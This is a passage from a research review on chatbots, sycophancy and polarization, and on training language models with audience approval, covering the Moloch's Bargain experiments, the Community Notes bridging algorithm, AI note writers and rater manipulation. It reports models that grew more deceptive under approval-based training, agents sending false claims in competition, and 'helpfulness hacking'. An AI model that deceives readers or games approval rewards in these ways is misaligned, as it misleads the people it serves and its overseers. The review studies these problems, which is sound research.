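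These results are compatible with the earlier experiment on personal quarrels, in which an endorsing AI left people more convinced that they were right than a disapproving one did. Both studies suggest that more sycophancy is worse than less. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they too would have concluded that sycophancy pushes people apart, by about 0.18 SD. But only they tested whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none, because the quarrel experiment had no group that made up its mind without AI.

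Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, whereas the people discussing quarrels preferred the endorsing model. Perhaps users like some agreement but get tired of more. The ordinary chatbot was already more sycophantic than 73.5% of the 102 other models the researchers tested with the same opening messages.

The convergence doesn't show political depolarization, because most of the problems had nothing to do with parties and no one was asked how they felt about people who leaned the other way. People's choices may have converged because they all received similar information, which is good if the information is accurate. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on problems with a correct answer, but on a question of taste or values, giving people similar information could simply make them more alike.

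There is less evidence on politics itself. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarized issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models instructed to be more sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

Chatbots can moderate people's views when designed to do so. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research in which long conversations with a language model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It also describes a study of five-minute chats about moral questions. A chatbot told to change people's judgments succeeded, and the change lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Chatbots could also make views more extreme if instructed to do so.

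Rahman and colleagues' own experiment suggests that conversation can influence people even when the model is instructed not to recommend anything. They asked 200 US adults to advise someone facing a real dilemma. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same three models' ideas. Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The effect was moderate (0.37 to 0.51 SD) and had practically disappeared by the next task.

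This comes close to a test of format, because both groups received considerations written by AI and only one group could reply. But the conversations covered different material from the fixed text, so interaction may not be the only cause. A stricter test would show each reader the transcript of another participant's conversation.

### From feeds to chatbots

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one reader. Some findings about feeds could apply to chatbots, depending on how the feed produces the effect.

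The gap between what people engage with and what they say they want could carry over to chatbots through training. A developer who rewards a model for reactions or longer conversations relies on the same kind of signal as an engagement-based feed, but the resulting behavior may differ. On Twitter, engagement favored angry political posts, whereas Meta's experiment with heart reactions produced a cheerful chatbot that said goodbye too often. A chatbot trained on approval seems more likely to agree with its user's politics than to provoke an argument about them. This is a concern because, in Milli and colleagues' simulation, a feed based on people's stated preferences protected their own side from hostility but not the other side. Nobody has shown that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lead a model to side with users in its political replies.

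The null results from Facebook are weak evidence that training a chatbot on engagement would be harmless. The Meta experiments changed which posts people saw but not which posts existed. Over the years, millions of people can also learn from a ranking system what to write, and short experiments on individual feeds can't detect that. A chatbot's developer directly trains the model that writes the replies, so one update can change the replies that everyone receives.

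A second route is the model's context. A chatbot that searches the web or reads a public thread must select from other people's writing, as a feed does. If its search tool favors popular posts, it may receive more hostile ones. The model can then repeat the hostility, as Grok did, or summarize the dispute calmly. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same facts from civil and hostile sources, then comparing its replies and how readers feel about the other side.

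A chatbot's memory could have lasting effects similar to those of the accounts people followed on X. Suppose a chatbot infers that a user is conservative and stores this in the user's profile. If the company later makes the model less likely to agree with users, the profile will still be in the input, just as the activists' posts stayed in the chronological feed. An experiment that changes only the model might then find little difference. To test for this, researchers should include new users or clear some participants' memories.

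Other findings are harder to apply to chatbots because they depend on people interacting with one another. People can learn to express outrage from the likes they receive, but likes come from an audience, which a private chat doesn't have. A longer character limit gave people room to be polite, but a model under a token limit has different problems, such as running out of space to correct itself. Threads led people to answer each other more often, whereas a chatbot answers nearly every message anyway.

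The most uncertain case is the private conversation between political opponents. A chatbot might change a user's opinions because it can present the other side's arguments politely and without tiring. But it isn't a member of the other party, so a friendly chat with an AI playing a Republican may not teach a Democrat the same thing about Republicans as a friendly chat with a real one. Researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of believing they come from a person by having all participants talk to the same AI, telling only some of them that their partner is a person, and measuring opinions and warmth towards the other party separately. They would need to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

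## Training models on audience approval

Meta's model trained on hearts learned to please the person it was talking to. An advertiser or a political campaign instead wants a message that wins over as many readers as possible, and it can train a model to write one by using readers' choices as the reward.

### Competing for simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on three such tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions asked for persuasive but truthful writing. For example, a post had to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

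The audience consisted of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each persona was a short biography, and some were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same source text, reasoning before each one.
2. Each persona read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. The researchers kept the message that most personas preferred and discarded the other.
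4. They trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it.

The third step ignores the size of the majority, so a message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as a unanimous choice.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the personas had said. For a source text $a$, messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, a winner $m^*$ and comments $t_1$ to $t_{20}$, training minimized

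$$-\log \pi(m^* \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_k \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

The first term is imitation of the winner. The second rewards the model for anticipating the comments, which may explain why a pitch worked.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used GPT-4o to check the test messages for unwanted behavior. The table shows the results for text feedback. Imitation alone produced broadly similar results.

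| Task | Contests won against the untrained model | Behavior counted | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen 50.5%, Llama 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen 53.0%, Llama 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen 57.5%, Llama 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
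| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it gave a death toll of 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. El and Zou call this pattern a Moloch's bargain, meaning competitive success in exchange for weaker alignment.

El and Zou count any number missing from the source as disinformation, which includes true numbers and misses false claims without numbers. Populist language isn't necessarily dishonest either, although they treat it as a warning sign because it can oversimplify issues and divide people.

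The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. About 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained an unsupported number, up from 17, which is too large an increase to put down to chance. The increases in misrepresentation could be due to chance, since they amount to about four extra pitches for Qwen and three for Llama. The paper's summary also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from imitation alone with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback, and for elections it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

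Deception also explains little of the gain in approval. If every additional post with an unsupported number had won a contest it otherwise had an even chance of winning, Qwen's win rate would have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. In sales, the extra misrepresentation could account for at most 0.2 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from changes that the checks didn't count, such as a livelier style. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers.

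The training itself could have caused some of the harm, regardless of what the audience liked. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that training on Reddit posts had a similar effect. El and Zou instead trained models on messages the models had written, but compared them only with untrained models. If they had also trained a copy on randomly chosen messages, comparing the two trained versions would have shown how much of the harm came from the audience's choices.

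### How far the simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people. Participants compared 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and chose which would make a person more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports.

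This is good evidence that the simulated readers predicted reasonably well which sales pitches people prefer at first sight. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because few of the pitches were deceptive and nobody asked the people whether the pitches were accurate. The researchers didn't run the same test for campaign statements or social media posts.

The simulation also leaves out some ways real audiences punish dishonesty. The personas saw the messages but not the source texts, so they couldn't recognize invented details. They had to choose one of the two products, and they couldn't return it or leave a bad review. Some real audiences are just as easy to fool, since someone scrolling past a post about a bombing is unlikely to look up the death toll. The result therefore applies best to messages that readers judge quickly and never check.

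The harms also depended on who the readers were. When El and Zou replaced the readers' biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models won even more contests on average. Populist language still rose, by an average of 19.3%, and misrepresentation rose by 18.0%. But unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The results from the biographies would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular audience will affect a model.

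*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses and classified 12.6% of them as misaligned. Most of the misaligned emails contained false claims that the agents could have checked. The agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one. Nobody had trained them on an audience's choices, so the study doesn't replicate El and Zou's result or test their explanation, but it shows that models can mislead others in a competitive setting without such training.

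A developer that offers training as a service can refuse some of these uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, the company rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Rewarding approval from people who disagree

Cross-group approval, also called bridging, rewards messages that appeal to people who usually disagree. Under majority approval, a message can win by pleasing one side and angering the other. The best-known example of bridging is the scoring system behind Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X described earlier. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system when X was still Twitter and the program was called Birdwatch.

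Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. The rater factor $f_u$ represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor $f_n$ represents the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and the system ranks notes by it.

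In an invented example, 80% of the audience belongs to one group and 20% to another. The majority gives note A a 1 and the minority gives it a 0, while everyone gives note B a 0.7. Let the majority's factor be +1 and the minority's −1, and set $\mu$ and the rater intercepts to zero. For note A,

$$i_A + f_A = 1, \qquad i_A - f_A = 0,$$

so $i_A$ and $f_A$ are both 0.5. For note B, the two groups agree, so $f_B$ is 0 and $i_B$ is 0.7.

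| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average rating | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher intercept. In this example, the intercept equals an average that weights each group equally, whatever its size. By the formula from the first section, with $\beta$ at 0.1, training with a reward based on the average would multiply the odds of A over B by about 2.7, while a reward based on the intercept would divide them by about 7.4.

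The real system has to estimate all of these terms from the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues chose the values that minimize

$$\sum (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2),$$

with the penalties added up over all raters and notes. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the system explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it credits a note with being helpful. The penalties, known as regularization, also lower the scores of notes with few ratings. If ten people rated note B in the example, its intercept would fall from 0.70 to 0.68, and with five people it would fall to 0.67.

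In the original version, a note appeared publicly if its intercept was at least 0.40. Both notes in the example reach that threshold only because the example leaves out $\mu$ and the raters' leniency, which would account for part of the notes' ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones in a survey of Twitter users who weren't contributors. One simpler method selected notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. Notes selected by the new method did better with both parties, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. In a later survey, people who saw a selected note were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone.

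### Training models to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train a model that writes notes, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected note intercept and use it as the reward. People would still rate every finished note and decide which ones the public sees.

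The name can be misleading, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on citation counts. Citation counts measure popularity and can come entirely from one school of thought, so they are closer to the average in the example than to the intercept.

Predicted ratings can also help without being used for training. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a system in which a model drafts several notes and a simulated jury of diverse raters picks the best. Contributors found the selected notes significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones.

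X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months, using ordinary models with careful instructions and no training on ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its 1,614 notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

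Of these AI notes, 13.1% became public, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker attribute the gap largely to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18).

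R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found a much larger advantage across all AI writers. From September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of their notes became public, more than double the human rate. But part of the difference may come from the choice of posts, because AI writers work on posts that users have flagged, while human contributors can write about any post.

X's own team trained CN Grok, a version of Grok, on what Community Notes contributors had previously found helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is part of a larger system called the Community Writer. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became public, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

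These figures show that the whole system works well by Community Notes' own standard, but they don't show how much the training contributed. The system also selects promising posts, drafts notes with an ordinary Grok model, filters the drafts, and deletes notes whose first ratings are poor. On a random 10% of posts, the team let the ordinary model submit a note alongside CN Grok's, which it could have used to measure the effect of training, but it doesn't report how the two compared. It also says little about the training method, so CN Grok may not follow the 2025 proposal closely.

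In February 2026, X tried another way to collect such feedback by letting some Community Notes contributors ask an AI for a first draft and then suggest changes. Keith Coleman of X described this as a source of "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

### When agreement is the wrong target

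A note can be true even if one side rejects it. If note A in the example is accurate and note B is vague, ranking by the intercept still favors B. Defenders can point to the accuracy of the notes that do appear. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found that 97% were entirely accurate.

That figure doesn't cover accurate notes that never became public. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. Under realistic rating patterns, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even when all the raters were honest. Such a mistake leaves a post on X without a note, but it could do more damage in training, because the model would learn to avoid accurate statements that one group dislikes, and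 a chatbot usually has to say something in their place.

Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The natural defense is a separate accuracy check. For example, the Community Writer compares screenshots of a post and of the cited sources before it submits a note about an image or video. This can catch a source that doesn't match the post, but it may miss a matching source that is used misleadingly.

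Training for cross-group approval can also make a model bland. If saying that opinions differ is the safest way to satisfy everyone, the model may say so even when the evidence clearly favors one side. Li and colleagues expect a simple version of their method to produce an "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest giving some reward for new styles and new ways of framing the facts. But a novel note isn't necessarily more informative, so the model could learn to pursue novelty instead of inoffensiveness.

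Li and Bakker's results give some reason to hope that AI-written notes won't be bland. The AI notes were longer than human ones and cited more sources, and raters were about as likely to say that they provided important context. Raters were less likely to call the AI notes biased but more likely to say that a note wasn't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. However, the AI had not been trained to maximize ratings, so these results don't show what effect that training would have.

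Another objection is that somebody has to decide which groups count. Community Notes infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings instead of asking for their party, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. But the ratings alone don't determine where the neutral point lies. In the example, a factor of 0.4 for the majority and −1.6 for the minority would fit the ratings just as well as +1 and −1. Note A's intercept would then be 0.8, the same as its average, and A would win. In the real system, the penalties determine the neutral point, and they don't necessarily give both groups equal weight. The survey results among Democrats and Republicans are therefore better evidence than the formula that the method bridges political groups.

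A developer could avoid the problem by recruiting raters from known groups and counting each group equally. For a chatbot, though, the relevant groups change with the question. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters may agree completely about a quarrel that divides two roommates. Most chatbot replies also have only one reader, and publishing them wouldn't necessarily attract others, since the typical public reply by Grok gets no likes. The developer would probably need paid panels, which could judge only a small sample of replies.

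Raters can also coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes tow center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The investigation found at least 20 other such requests from this channel and another.

Community Notes defends against this by filtering raters. The original version ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, a filter of this kind removed most bad raters while they were rare. It failed once they made up about 12% of all raters and consistently marked down helpful notes, because they had shifted the verdicts with which the filter compared their ratings. At that point the algorithm published none of the truly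 helpful notes. Smaller groups could suppress notes of one political slant by targeting them.

A campaign would need a very large number of people to make up twelve percent of all contributors, but far fewer to dominate the ratings of one note. Model training could be less vulnerable to such a campaign than the display of notes is. X has to decide within hours whether to show a note, whereas a developer can wait, discard suspicious ratings and train on months of data, so one day of manipulated ratings would have little effect. A group that kept up its campaign for months could still train the reward model to favor what the group prefers.
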